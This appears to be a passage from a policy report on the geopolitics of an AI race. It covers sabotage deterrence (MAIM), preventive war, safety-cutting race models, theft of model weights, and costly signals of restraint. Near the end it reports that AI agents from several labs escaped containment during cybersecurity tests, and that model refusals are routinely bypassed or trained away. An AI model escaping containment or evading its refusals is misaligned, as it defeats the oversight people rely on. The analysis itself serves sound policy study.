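Abecassis also reports on tabletop exercises in which players represent the United States and China. The two sides often sabotaged each other, and both slowed down, but he had not seen any amount of spying, cyberattacks or even bombing stop AI development. He admits the sample is small. The players were also guessing at the effects of attacks that nobody has tried.

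But a delay may be enough for a close rival to catch up. In the earlier example of an accelerating takeoff, a leader three months ahead ended up 6.7 times as capable as its rival. If sabotage delays the leader by one month while the rival keeps working, the gap falls to 4.8 times. A two-month delay reduces it to 2.8 times, and a three-month delay brings the two sides level. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay argues that stealing the leader's model should also count as sabotage, since it closes the gap in the same way.

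This helps China much more than Russia, which has no AI programme close to the frontier. After each delay, Russia would be in the same position as before and would have to attack again. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that such a country might prefer an outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. China's companies might not keep up either, even with equally good software, because they have fewer chips.

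### Would the leader believe the threat?

Rehman and colleagues point out that the leader loses its project whether it gives in to the threat of sabotage or carries on and the rival sabotages it. The threat therefore gives the leader little reason to stop before the attack.

Suppose success is worth 20 times what the project costs. A leader that cares only about the average result should try whenever its chance of getting past the saboteurs is above 5%. Winning a race to superintelligence might be worth far more than that, so sabotage would have to be almost certain to succeed to deter the leader. Otherwise, MIRI concludes in its critique, the rival has to threaten something else the leader values. Strategists call this deterrence by punishment, as opposed to deterrence by denial, which only makes the forbidden project likely to fail. Punishment is often considered more dangerous because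 each side may keep escalating.

Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM would be useful even against a leader that refused to stop. The leader would have to divert money from research to protection, and it might choose safer methods to avoid those that provoke sabotage. If it ignored several rounds of escalation, everyone would know what it wanted. They also doubt that any government would press on whatever the consequences. Abecassis partly agrees. He thinks leaders are often cautious and might give up a gamble that looked good on average if they were very likely to lose a huge investment, but that fear or ambition could also make them reckless.

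The rival also has to be willing to carry out its threat. The first Trump administration declared in 2018 that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might choose to risk American domination rather than a nuclear war. American officials might assume that China was bluffing. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing.

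Governments now regard training an AI model as ordinary business and bombing a data centre as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They are right that ideas about deterrence can change quickly, but everyone had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima before governments accepted mutual assured destruction. A country that bombed an AI project would have to justify the attack by what the AI might do.

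Their account of secret sabotage also contains a tension. They say MAIM works even if nobody knows who carried out an attack, because the project still suffers. But they also want rivals to use early attacks to warn the leader that it has crossed a line. A laboratory whose training run fails for unknown reasons may blame its own engineers. If it doesn't know it was attacked, it can't learn from the attack what a rival wants. A rival that wants to send a message has to accept some of the blame, and so some risk of retaliation.

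### Could the fighting stay limited?

Rehman and colleagues fear that two states watching each other for the critical moment would end up in "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the condition that kept the peace in the Cold War, when neither superpower could gain by striking first. MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first, on evidence that will usually be ambiguous.

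Arnold, in AI Frontiers, describes how this could escalate. One government expects the other to attack if it thinks superintelligence is near, so it considers attacking the other's forces or AI projects first. The other government reasons the same way. This is the first-strike problem from the last section, except that each side must also guess how far the other's research has progressed.

Damage might also spread further than the attacker intended. The same data centres may serve banks, hospitals and the armed forces, so an attack meant to stop one research project could look like an attack on the whole economy. Building AI research centres in remote places, as *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends, would reduce the deaths from a strike and perhaps the pressure to retaliate. Remote sites wouldn't help much if the leader could also run the research in its commercial data centres.

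The result of sabotage depends heavily on what the attacker does with its own AI. If China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate. He expects a better result if China offered to limit its own development in exchange. He thinks a China worried enough to attack would probably be willing to make that offer.

Hendrycks and Khoja's main defence is that states will be tempted to sabotage each other anyway, so an agreed escalation ladder, with talks about which projects are unacceptable, should be safer than leaving each government to improvise. This argument is persuasive if the temptation is unavoidable, but much weaker if most governments would otherwise never consider attacking a data centre, because the planning and threats could then lead them to do it.

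The disagreement matters in practice because a government can't fully follow both sides' advice. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that an opaque, heavily protected race would cause panic, so they want AI projects to stay visible and vulnerable. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) call for the United States to make its AI industry more resilient.

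### How likely is an attack?

Taking the United States as the leader and China as the rival, Delaney estimates a 25% chance that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months. He gets this figure by multiplying three estimates. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence. If China does expect this, he thinks there is a 60% chance that it will respond with attacks that set American AI back by at least six months. He then gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

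By his own definitions, though, the delay has already happened by the second step, and the chance of getting that far is $0.7 \times 0.6$, or 42%. The 25% covers only the cases in which the United States then gives in. In the other 17% or so, China carries out damaging attacks and the United States refuses to back down. This is the most dangerous outcome, and on these numbers it is about two-thirds as likely as the one MAIM's supporters hope for. All three inputs are one researcher's guesses, so the exact figures matter less than the general point that a fairly high chance of successful sabotage brings a substantial chance of a wider war.

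Delaney also separates whether states will behave this way from whether anyone should want them to. Someone might accept some bombing to get a long pause if they think people have almost no chance of keeping superintelligence under control without one, but might not if they think a nuclear war would be nearly as bad as losing control.

RAND has also studied the risk of open attack. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, applies the factors that push states towards preventive war to AGI. It considers attacks to secure the benefits of AGI for the attacker as well as attacks to deny them to a rival, so the leader might attack too. According to the newsletter Import AI, the final version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, finds that AGI could make war more likely if people believe in powerful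 AI. The newsletter says this gives people who advise governments an uncomfortable choice, because explaining how much AI could change might make an attack more likely.

The strongest reason to expect restraint may be that the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over something that looks as harmless as training software. Rendall and colleagues make this argument, drawing on Burdette and Demelash and on Wildeford and Delaney. Politicians may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have seen it. But Rendall and colleagues note that the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a government might do so again if it could see that its rival's AI was going through an intelligence explosion.

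Present behaviour supports the sceptics. Mazarr observes that neither government seems to expect a sudden, decisive loss, and that Chinese experts mostly see a long competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Abecassis asks why, if the logic of MAIM is so strong, nobody has gone beyond restricting exports to threaten or sabotage AI projects. Possibly nobody yet believes the danger is close, so today's restraint may be a poor guide to how the same governments would behave in an actual takeoff.

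### What a sudden takeoff changes

Delaney thinks an attack is most likely if a takeoff lasts months or a few years, which is long enough for China to notice and short enough for the United States to gain a decisive lead. If power shifts slowly, a rival has little reason to attack, as in Fearon's model. Mazarr expects AI to improve gradually, in many small steps and at different times in different fields. If a takeoff is extremely fast, the rival may not find out until it is too late.

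A discontinuous takeoff near the short end of that range would make MAIM much less safe. The ladder works by giving both sides time to react. A rival that starts with covert sabotage has to find out whether it worked, give the leader a chance to respond, and then decide whether to go further. If each step takes a month and the leader needs only two months to become unbeatable, the rival has time for only two steps, so it might skip the mild ones and start with missiles. Mazarr and his colleagues add that a leader that reached superintelligence before the attack could prevent it, which gives the rival another reason to hurry.

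Less time also means worse evidence. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival will begin a takeoff this year. Its intelligence service would raise the alarm in 90% of real cases, but also in 10% of years when nothing was happening. If the alarm sounds, the chance that the takeoff is real is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 0.32$$

In the last section, a state that would lose only 1 out of 10 by going to war attacked once it was 22% sure of a secret project. That state would attack here too, and about two out of three such attacks would hit a country with no takeoff under way. If a second, independent report of the same quality agreed with the first, the probability would rise to 81%, and fewer than one attack in five would be a mistake. The state would have time to wait for that report if the takeoff were slow, but might not if it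 were sudden.

The government's starting belief matters just as much. If it had put the chance of a takeoff at 1% instead of 5%, the same alarm would raise its estimate to only about 8%, and it would not attack. Import AI describes the same pattern, drawing on the RAND study. Talk of an imminent American breakthrough could make China more likely to act on a false alarm, even if nothing had changed in American laboratories.

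A government that expected no warning it could act on might attack while its rival was still collecting chips. Many of those chips come from Taiwan, whose status the United States and China already dispute. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. According to Delaney, attacks on AI data centres in the United States would seem less outlandish once fighting had broken out over Taiwan.

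## What can a rival do short of attack?

A government that decides against attacking the leader has other options, but most don't stay open for long. Suppose again that the leader automates its AI research in spring and has superintelligence by autumn. Before spring, the rival can still build data centres and weapons, find allies and restrict the leader's supplies. Between spring and autumn, it has time for little more than theft, bargaining and moving its nuclear forces. After autumn, if the leader's advantage is decisive, the rival can only rely on what it prepared earlier or submit. A growing economic lead can also remove options, as in Sytsma's model.

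### Racing with less caution

A rival can try to catch up by cutting safety work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which every team can do this. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ builds the first AI, which works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, $1 - e$ if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here $e$ measures enmity, and at $e = 1$ losing the race is as bad as a disaster.

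Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. To overtake a leader with safety level $s$, the rival has to cut its own safety to just below $s - \Delta$, which is also its chance of success if it wins. If it stays behind, it can expect $s(1-e)$. It therefore overtakes if

$$s - \Delta > s(1-e), \quad \text{or} \quad s > \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

The leader can stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than $\Delta/e$, where $\Delta$ is its lead and $e$ is the level of enmity. When enmity is 1, a lead of 0.2 means an 80% chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.8 means a 20% chance. If enmity falls to 0.5, the risk with the smaller lead drops from 80% to 60%.

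In this model, a close race is the most dangerous. If one state suddenly jumped far ahead and both sides could see it, the leader would be more careful, because its rival would no longer gain by taking risks with safety. The most dangerous period would be just before the jump, when giving up a little safety might still decide who wins.

What the teams know also matters. The model gives each team a random capability between 0 and $\mu$. A high $\mu$ means that skill counts for more than cutting corners. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

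| Teams | $\mu$ | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the danger is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak. When all capabilities are public, two strong teams also take risks if they are closely matched. But openness can be safer than private knowledge when the teams are less hostile and cutting corners makes a big difference, as in the last row.

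This complicates MAIM supporters' advice that AI projects should stay visible to rivals. Visibility might prevent a panicked attack but also make both sides less careful. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can damage the trust teams need for an agreement.

The model leaves out a lot that matters to a state that is behind. Capabilities are fixed, so a state can't catch up through theft or by buying chips. Enmity is capped at 1, so the model doesn't cover a government that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. And a state whose main problem is a shortage of chips may gain little from skipping safety tests.

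### Copying and stealing

Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* lists several ways to catch up quickly: espionage, leaked model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), new training methods that work on older hardware, and distillation, in which a weaker model learns to imitate a stronger one. These methods work less well if the leading model also depends on special hardware, unusual data and experienced staff. A rival could also try to hire those staff. In a scenario from the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, competitors poach researchers from the company behind a breakthrough, and another company matches the breakthrough after four months.

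Theft is probably the quickest route. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their model weights unless their own government helps. A rival therefore has good reason to steal them before the leader's government takes over security. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants US agencies to agree on security guidelines for weights and test them in a government facility. It also wants the government to help companies counter distillation by adversaries.

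In the earlier example of an accelerating takeoff, a rival that started three months behind but needed only a month to put a stolen model to work would cut the leader's advantage from 6.7 times to 2.8 times. This assumes the rival had enough chips to continue at the leader's pace. If the leader's doublings kept getting shorter, even a one-month lag would soon become a large gap, and the rival would have to steal again.

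### Withholding supplies and finding partners

Taiwan could slow the leader by withholding advanced chips, and the Netherlands could do so by withholding the machines that print them. China refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in motors and electronics, and could withhold those.

But an embargo cuts off only future supplies. Suppose the leader's stock of chips normally doubles every year. After three months, a complete embargo would leave it with 16% fewer chips than it would otherwise have had, and after a year, 50% fewer. The effect could be smaller still if the leader is improving its AI through better software on existing chips. Supply controls therefore have to start well before a takeoff, which gives the leader time to find other suppliers. A superpower could probably also build much of the supply chain at home within several years.

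A rival can also pool its resources with other states. Allies might contribute chips, researchers, electricity or a large market, and a nuclear-armed ally might help deter the leader. Having fewer separate projects also reduces the risk of disaster in most versions of Armstrong and colleagues' model, and they consider encouraging groups to merge the most useful way to reduce the number. Partners gain most by sharing their best models and methods, but these are what each would least like another government to have. Partners that already share intelligence and military technology could share AI models and methods much sooner than a coalition formed in a crisis.

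### Protecting the nuclear deterrent

If the rival has nuclear weapons, it can build more of them or make them harder to find. In the earlier example of an attack on China's 600 warheads, an average of three got through. With 1,200 warheads, the average would be six. The result would be the same if China kept 600 but hid them well enough that 10% survived the first strike instead of 5%.

Building 600 warheads takes years, but mobile launchers and any submarines that are ready for sea can leave their bases within days. Dispersal is therefore one of the few useful responses to a sudden takeoff. However, crews and equipment can't stay out indefinitely, and the leader might take the movement as preparation for an attack. The rival also has to disperse its forces before the leader's AI gets good enough to track them.

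### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy is for a state that doesn't want to depend on getting to AGI first. They wrote it for the United States, but a rival could use much of it. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's rapidly changing AI-enabled forces. Their approach is inspired by the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They hope it would deter conflict and leave later leaders as many options as possible. The strategy isn't intended to win the race or slow it.

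*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog's critique of the strategy, describes in more detail what the state would do. The state would harden and disperse its AI infrastructure, add backup capacity, protect important staff and develop defensive AI systems. A new Strategic AI Response Agency would help produce countermeasures quickly, while a National Intelligence Center for AI would monitor foreign AI programmes and look for dangerous military applications.

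According to the blog, the case for Rideout is that a sprint to AGI relies on too many assumptions: the United States gets there first, the benefits arrive quickly, rivals don't attack, the advantage lasts, and society copes with the disruption. If each independently had an 80% chance of being true, there would be only a 33% chance that all five were true.

Rideout also depends on the pace of change, and works best if organisations take time to use AGI, its benefits spread gradually, and followers can catch up. A defence that takes six months to develop is useful if weapons change every two years, but not if they change every month. Similarly, protecting a data centre doesn't help much if the AI inside it is obsolete. The blog's most serious objection is that, if AI improves itself quickly, a state that rides out the transition may only delay the point at which it can no longer compete.

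According to the blog, Frelinger and Mueller also contradict themselves about intelligence. They doubt that states can tell when a rival is close to AGI, but expect the new centre to spot dangerous applications in time. These are different tasks, and the second is easier when the application is physical and visible, such as a fleet of drones, though it might be no easier with a cyberweapon. The blog also questions whether Rideout would be cheap, since dispersal and backups use money and engineers that could otherwise improve the AI. China might also see an American effort to harden its AI industry as preparation for a confrontation.

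Mazarr proposes a similar strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. A state would hide, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure, keep up with the leading models, and make sure it could retaliate in several ways after an attack. The strategy relies on his expectation that progress will be gradual and that many of the advantages of superintelligence will take years to become usable. He accepts that crossing a single profound threshold could change how governments behave, but he thinks the strategy would still help absorb the shock.

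### Could the runner-up win later?

A rival may also do better in the long run if the leader suffers more from its own AI. Jackson's 2026 RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, compares getting to advanced AI first to winning a sprint that is followed by a marathon. In the marathon, states accumulate the benefits of AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption.

This could favour the runner-up. Suppose AI brings the winner benefits worth 100 a year but causes costs of 97. After five years alone with the technology, the winner has a net gain of 15. A runner-up then gets the same AI and keeps its costs 5% lower, at about 92. It gains almost 8 a year and overtakes the winner's total in a little over three years. If the winner's costs were 102, it would lose 2 a year, while the runner-up would gain about 3.

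Jackson suggests many ways to reduce these harms. Companies could limit how quickly AI agents act and which systems they can enter. Power companies and other infrastructure operators could keep manual controls in case AI fails. Data-centre operators could learn to shut down one misbehaving system without switching off the whole site. The runner-up could also learn from the winner's accidents.

However, a 5% saving matters this much only if costs are very high. If they were 20 instead of 97, the winner would gain 80 a year and the runner-up 81, so the runner-up would need 400 years to make up a five-year head start. The example also keeps the benefits constant and assumes that the runner-up eventually gets the same AI. A winner whose AI kept improving itself could pull further ahead, and one with a decisive military advantage could stop anyone else from competing.

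### Bargaining and submitting

The rival might instead offer the leader a deal. It could promise supplies, access to its market or limits on its own AI in return for some of the benefits of the leader's AI. Such a deal might take only a small share of the leader's gains. If the leader thinks there is a 10% chance of a war that would wipe out half of what it hopes to gain, it should be willing to give up as much as 5% of those gains to remove the risk.

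But the offer becomes less attractive as the leader finds other suppliers and needs less help. The commitment problem also makes the leader's promise to share later almost worthless. The rival would do better to ask for something it can hold immediately, such as advanced chips on its own territory or a copy of a model. The leader would be reluctant to hand these over, since the rival could use them to race.

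If bargaining fails and the leader's advantage becomes decisive, the rival can submit. Rendall and colleagues describe this as a change from anarchy, in which no authority stands above states, to hierarchy. Submission could begin with inspections or the closure of an AI project. It might end with the surrender of nuclear weapons, which would be very hard to reverse. A rival that submits early may get better terms because the leader still wants its cooperation. But it may give up its independence to a leader that would never have gained a decisive advantage. A working nuclear deterrent lets the rival put off this choice, at least where its survival is concerned.

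### What can middle powers do?

Countries such as Japan, India and the members of the European Union have much less chance of winning the race. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* says that they and other middle powers hope to gain an advantage in part of the AI industry, such as chips, data centres, energy or talent, to become less dependent on Washington and Beijing. It is unclear whether this can work if each new model continues to need enormous amounts of money, energy and computing power.

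A middle power that controls an essential supply can delay a superpower, but probably not for more than a few years. Taiwan would also risk its own security by cutting off the United States. Britain and France have nuclear weapons, but they would struggle to use them to stop another country's AI research. Nuclear threats are poorly suited to gradual pressure, and it is hard to say how much AI progress would justify carrying one out.

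Many middle powers will probably ally with one superpower and hope that it wins. For this to turn out well, the superpower has to gain a decisive lead first, keep control of its AI and avoid a devastating war. If the chances of these were 50%, 80% and 80%, the strategy would succeed about a third of the time. Even if it did, the smaller country could not stop its protector from violating its sovereignty. The Indian companies that lost access to Mythos within days in June 2026 experienced a mild form of this dependence.

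Middle powers have much better prospects if AI progress slows down. Technical progress stalls and investment dries up at the start of the Centre for Future Generations scenario in which a company matches a breakthrough after four months. During that slowdown, Europe's best AI company almost matches the American and Chinese leaders. Measures to limit damage from other countries' AI are useful whether or not progress slows. Jackson adds that countries that stay out of the sprint avoid its expense and can wait to see which uses of AI work.

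### What China does in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025 by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors, describes how a rival might behave as it falls behind. An American company automates programming in early 2027 and all of its AI research by September, when progress is 50 times faster than in 2025. The United States and China both nationalise their AI efforts, try to reach self-improving AI first, and tighten security to prevent theft. Most other countries learn about the race only when a whistleblower goes to *The New York Times*, and they cannot stop it.

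China nationalises and races because the scenario assumes that a small lead becomes enormous once AI does the research. A superhuman coder makes research five times faster from March 2027, and a superhuman AI researcher makes it 25 times faster from July. At those speeds, a rival that stayed three months behind would trail by 15 months of ordinary research in July and by a little over six years of it in November. A government that believed this would have little reason to wait for the technology to spread.

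*Inference Magazine*'s review of *AI 2027* expects much less acceleration, mainly because computing power for experiments is scarce. The fictional company has 200,000 AI coders but only about 25 top-end chips per coder to test their ideas. The review estimates that superhuman coders would make research 1.2 to 3 times as fast. A rival three months behind in July would then trail by about three and a half to nine months of ordinary research. At the lower end, China could keep buying chips, copying, and using AI throughout its economy.

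The tight security on both sides follows from a different assumption, that stolen research would let the other side catch up. If leading AI depended heavily on equipment and experienced staff, theft would be less useful and secrecy less important.

The scenario also shows how bargaining can fail. Most of the American public wants to negotiate, but the company's leaders see no reason to stop while the country is winning, and the president agrees. He hopes that China won't go to war, or that a deal will be possible before a war becomes nuclear. In this ending the AI later kills everyone. In the other ending the government slows down, and superintelligences negotiate a new world order on behalf of their countries, which requires China to have AI good enough to negotiate with.

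The president's choice makes sense only if AI can give the United States a decisive advantage. According to the review, this is doubtful because new weapons would still have to overcome existing deterrence. The review also argues that great powers would be frightened rather than pleased to see deterrence weaken, and would want to check each other's capabilities. In that case China would have a better chance of a deal, but it would still have to make the offer before the US government believed it had won.

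### How much time does each option need?

The times below are rough estimates for a scenario in which the rival notices the takeoff as it begins and the leader's advantage becomes decisive six months later.

| Option | When it is most useful | Time needed | Is six months enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race with less caution | Before the lead opens | Days to cut safety work, years to add many chips | Only if the rival is already close |
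| Steal or copy the leader's AI | Before the lead opens and while it widens | Weeks to months, if spies are in place | Possibly, if the rival has enough chips |
| Disperse nuclear forces | While the lead widens | Days to weeks | Yes |
| Enlarge nuclear forces | Before the lead opens | Years | No |
| Withhold supplies | Before the lead opens | Days to announce, a year or more to have much effect | Probably not |
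| Join with other states | Before the lead opens | Months to years | Only with existing partners |
| Harden and disperse AI infrastructure | Before the lead opens | Months for backups, years for new sites | Only for small improvements |
| Bargain for a share | Before the lead opens and while it widens | Weeks to months | Yes, but the terms get worse |
| Submit | After the lead is decisive, or earlier for better terms | Days to weeks | Yes |

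## Can the leader convince rivals that it will not use its advantage?

A rival has less reason to race the leader, steal its technology or disperse its own nuclear forces if it expects the leader to leave it alone. That depends on which of roughly four things the leader does with its advantage. It could use force or threats to stop rival AI programmes, but a rival that saw this coming would have good reason to attack first. It could hold the advantage in reserve, much as Truman did with the atomic bomb, though that did not stop Stalin from building his own. It could share the benefits of its AI. Or it could limit its own freedom to use that AI against others.

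Patell and Guest call the last choice restraint. They ask how the United States could credibly commit not to threaten its adversaries' survival, even if AI made it easy to do so. The leader would still get the advantage, unlike a state that gave up superintelligence or deliberately kept its rivals' AI level with its own. They argue that restraint is in the United States' own interest, because a preventive war would do it great harm even if it won. They note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war.

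A leader that promises restraint in this sense commits to fairly little. It could respect its rival's independence and still drive a much harder bargain over trade or disputed territory. Fearon argues that the prospect of worse terms can be enough to start a war.

### Why a promise might not last

Patell and Guest identify two obstacles. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a promise made now has to hold when the leader is far stronger. How the United States behaves today may be a poor guide to how it would behave with almost nothing to constrain it. Penalties can also become less effective as the economy grows. A deposit worth 10% of a country's yearly output would be worth only 1% if AI made the economy ten times larger.

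The other obstacle is the type shift problem. In models of signalling, a state's "type" is a hidden characteristic, in this case how much it wants to use its advantage against rivals. Most models keep the type fixed, but elections replace political leaders, and leaders change their minds. A rival might trust the current president and still worry about the next one. It might also expect anyone's aims to become more aggressive as domination becomes possible. No official has ever held that much power, so the rival has no past behavior to reassure it.

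### Four kinds of costly signal

An aggressive leader can make a costless promise as easily as a restrained leader can, so the rival learns little from it. A costly signal is meant to be more convincing. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) distinguishes four kinds, according to whether the state bears the cost now or later and whether the cost depends on what it does afterwards.

**Tying hands** means accepting a penalty that applies only if the state breaks its word. A president might publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that voters and foreign governments would punish a breach. Patell and Guest doubt this would be enough. American voters might not mind a broken promise to an adversary if the United States gained from it, and other governments could do little to punish a country that dominated them.

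**Sunk costs** are paid now, whatever happens later. The United States could fund research on making AI systems reliably follow rules about sovereignty. But AI developers want reliable systems anyway, so a rival might see nothing unusual in the spending.

**Installment costs** are costs that a state pays later, whatever happens. Quek's example is an American nuclear base in an allied country, which he estimates costs about $260 million a year to maintain. The continuing expense is a sign that the United States means to defend the ally.

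A state incurs **reducible costs** now but can recover or offset them later if it does what it said it would. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet military intelligence reported that American hospitals had been told to prepare for casualties. Such preparations cost money but make a war less harmful, so they made Kennedy's threat to fight more believable. According to Quek, this was one of the key reports Khrushchev received just before he proposed a peaceful settlement. A leader that wanted to signal restraint would instead hand over something it would get back only if it did not attack.

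Quek tested all four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults, who read about a country threatening war over a piece of territory. The signal's cost to the country was 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. At a cost of 10, every kind made the threat more believable. At a cost of 2, only reducible costs did. This is weak evidence about AI, because the experiment tested threats rather than reassurances, and the imaginary country was not about to gain overwhelming power.

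### The signalling game

The appendices to Patell and Guest's paper model the problem as a game with three moves:

1. The leader is either restrained or aggressive. It knows which, but the rival doesn't. The leader chooses a signal of size $m$.
2. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war, which costs each side $c$ and ends the game.
3. If there is no war, the leader gains a decisive advantage and decides whether to use it. Using it costs the rival $V_B$, which is more than $c$. An aggressive leader gains $V_D$, while a restrained one gains nothing.

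If the leader holds back, both sides get 0, apart from any cost of the signal.

Suppose that each side would lose 3 in a war, and that if the leader used its advantage, the rival would lose 10 and an aggressive leader would gain 8. The table shows what an aggressive leader ends up with if it sends a signal of size 9 and there is no war.

| Signal | If it uses its advantage | If it holds back |
|---|---|---|
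| Tying hands | −1 | 0 |
| Sunk costs | −1 | −9 |
| Installment costs | −1 | −9 |
| Reducible costs | −1 | 0 |

With tied-hands or reducible-cost signals, even an aggressive leader does better by holding back. The rival can work this out, so it doesn't attack, even though it still doesn't know which type of leader it faces. These signals work whenever the penalty is at least as large as the prize ($V_D \leq m$).

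Sunk costs fail as a signal of restraint because an aggressive leader can imitate them. Suppose a restrained leader spends 2 to show its good intentions, which is worthwhile if it prevents a war in which it would lose 3. An aggressive leader will also spend 2, wait for its advantage, use it to gain a prize worth 8 and finish with 6. Spending more doesn't help. A restrained leader would spend at most 3 to avoid the war, while an aggressive one would spend up to 11, because it avoids the war and also gains the prize. Any signal large enough to deter the aggressive leader would therefore deter the restrained one too. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

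Tying hands also fails if the penalty is small. If the prize is worth 8 and an aggressive leader would lose only 2 by breaking its promise, it can make the promise, break it and still gain 6. Even a penalty of 9 is too small if the prize turns out to be 80. So when the prize is very large, sunk and installment costs can't work by themselves, and the other two work only if the penalty grows with the prize.

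In the model, a signal can reveal an aggressive leader only in the unusual case where that leader is so afraid of leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because the rival might catch up, that it would rather fight now. With these numbers, the penalty would have to be at least 11 and the loss from a missed opportunity at least 3. The aggressive leader then refuses to give the signal, the rival correctly concludes that it is aggressive, and the result is war.

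To represent the type shift problem, Patell and Guest add a probability $p$ that a restrained leader becomes aggressive before the last move. The rival then holds back only if

$$p \leq \frac{c}{V_B}$$

In this example, the rival would tolerate at most a 30% chance that the leader will use its advantage before choosing to attack. If the rival would lose 9 in a war instead of 3, it would tolerate a chance of up to 90%. Nuclear weapons make a preventive attack less likely partly because they increase what the rival would lose in a war.

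The condition assumes that an aggressive leader would use its advantage. If the penalty is 9 and the prize is worth 8, it wouldn't, so a change of type would do no harm. But a new president might also value domination more than the old one did. If she valued the prize at 20, she would accept a penalty of 9. The penalty therefore has to be large enough to deter the most ambitious president the rival can plausibly imagine, and nobody knows who that is.

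### Removing the option to attack

The leader might instead make an attack impossible. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. One kind would ensure that American AI lacked the abilities needed for domination, such as designing new superweapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks. Another would let the AI have these abilities but ensure that it refused to use them, even on its own government's orders.

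Developers can't yet guarantee either. Users regularly get models to do things they are supposed to refuse, and anyone who has a model's files can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. The American think tank CNAS (2026) notes in *Sovereign Agents* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed in summer 2026 that their AI agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests. If a company can't reliably contain an agent during a test, it will have trouble assuring a foreign government of how that agent will behave in a war.

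Even a guarantee that worked would be hard to prove to the rival. The rival would have to believe that the AI systems it knew about were safe and that there were no others. To rule out a secret system, the rival might have to track most of the computing power in the United States. The leader would also not want to reveal how its models work, since the rival could copy them.

AI that never designs a weapon could still make discoveries that people turn into weapons. Blocking all research that could lead to such discoveries would also block much useful science. Since AI helps to build its successors, each system would also have to refuse to help build any that lacked the same guarantee. Patell and Guest warn that such refusals could be dangerous, because developers may need to change an AI's goals to prevent accidents. A method that could make respect for sovereignty permanent could also make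 a bad or badly worded rule permanent.

### What could a government do soon?

The more practical proposals would make an attack harder and more embarrassing without ruling it out. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their AI should behave. The government could then publish any changes, audit models with the rule removed, and limit who could use those models.

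The leader would have a credibility problem from the start. Earlier in 2026 the US government blacklisted Anthropic for restricting military use of its models. A rival could reasonably doubt that the same government would accept a model that refused to help it attack.

Another proposal is to give Congress more control over war. At present, presidents sometimes order limited attacks without asking Congress, report them within 48 hours and have 60 days before they must stop. Officials have also argued that some operations, such as the 2011 air strikes in Libya, don't count as "hostilities" under this rule. A new law would need careful wording to cover attacks run by AI. Patell and Guest point out that a 2014 bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An AI-run first strike might involve no soldiers and last only a few hours.

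Congress could also close gaps in its oversight of covert action, since a president can sometimes inform only eight of its senior members. The Defense Department could stop putting weapons developed with AI in its most secretive category of programme. And presidents could appoint officials with a record of caution about using force.

These measures could backfire. If the United States suddenly wrote special rules for AI-derived weapons, a rival might conclude that such weapons were nearly ready. Diplomacy carries less of this risk. Private assurances are easy to give and prove little, but regular meetings would let the rival see whether American aims were changing. They would also help the United States find out whether anyone believed its promises.

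At the moment, American officials mostly signal the opposite of restraint. According to Quaranto's *Rethinking the AI Arms Race*, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced a strategy in January 2026 to "accelerate America’s military AI dominance". CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* describes the first year of Trump's second term as marked by overseas raids and threats to seize land. The paper recommends a broader kind of restraint, with fewer military commitments abroad and more attention to the economy. It does not regard China's pursuit of AI dominance as a threat to American survival, and it argues that a gap with a rival matters only if it is large enough to undermine American security. A government that took this view would have less reason to use an AI lead aggressively, and its promises not to do so might be easier to believe.

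### Deposits, shields and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest also describe three mechanisms that they consider speculative and, at present, politically very unlikely.

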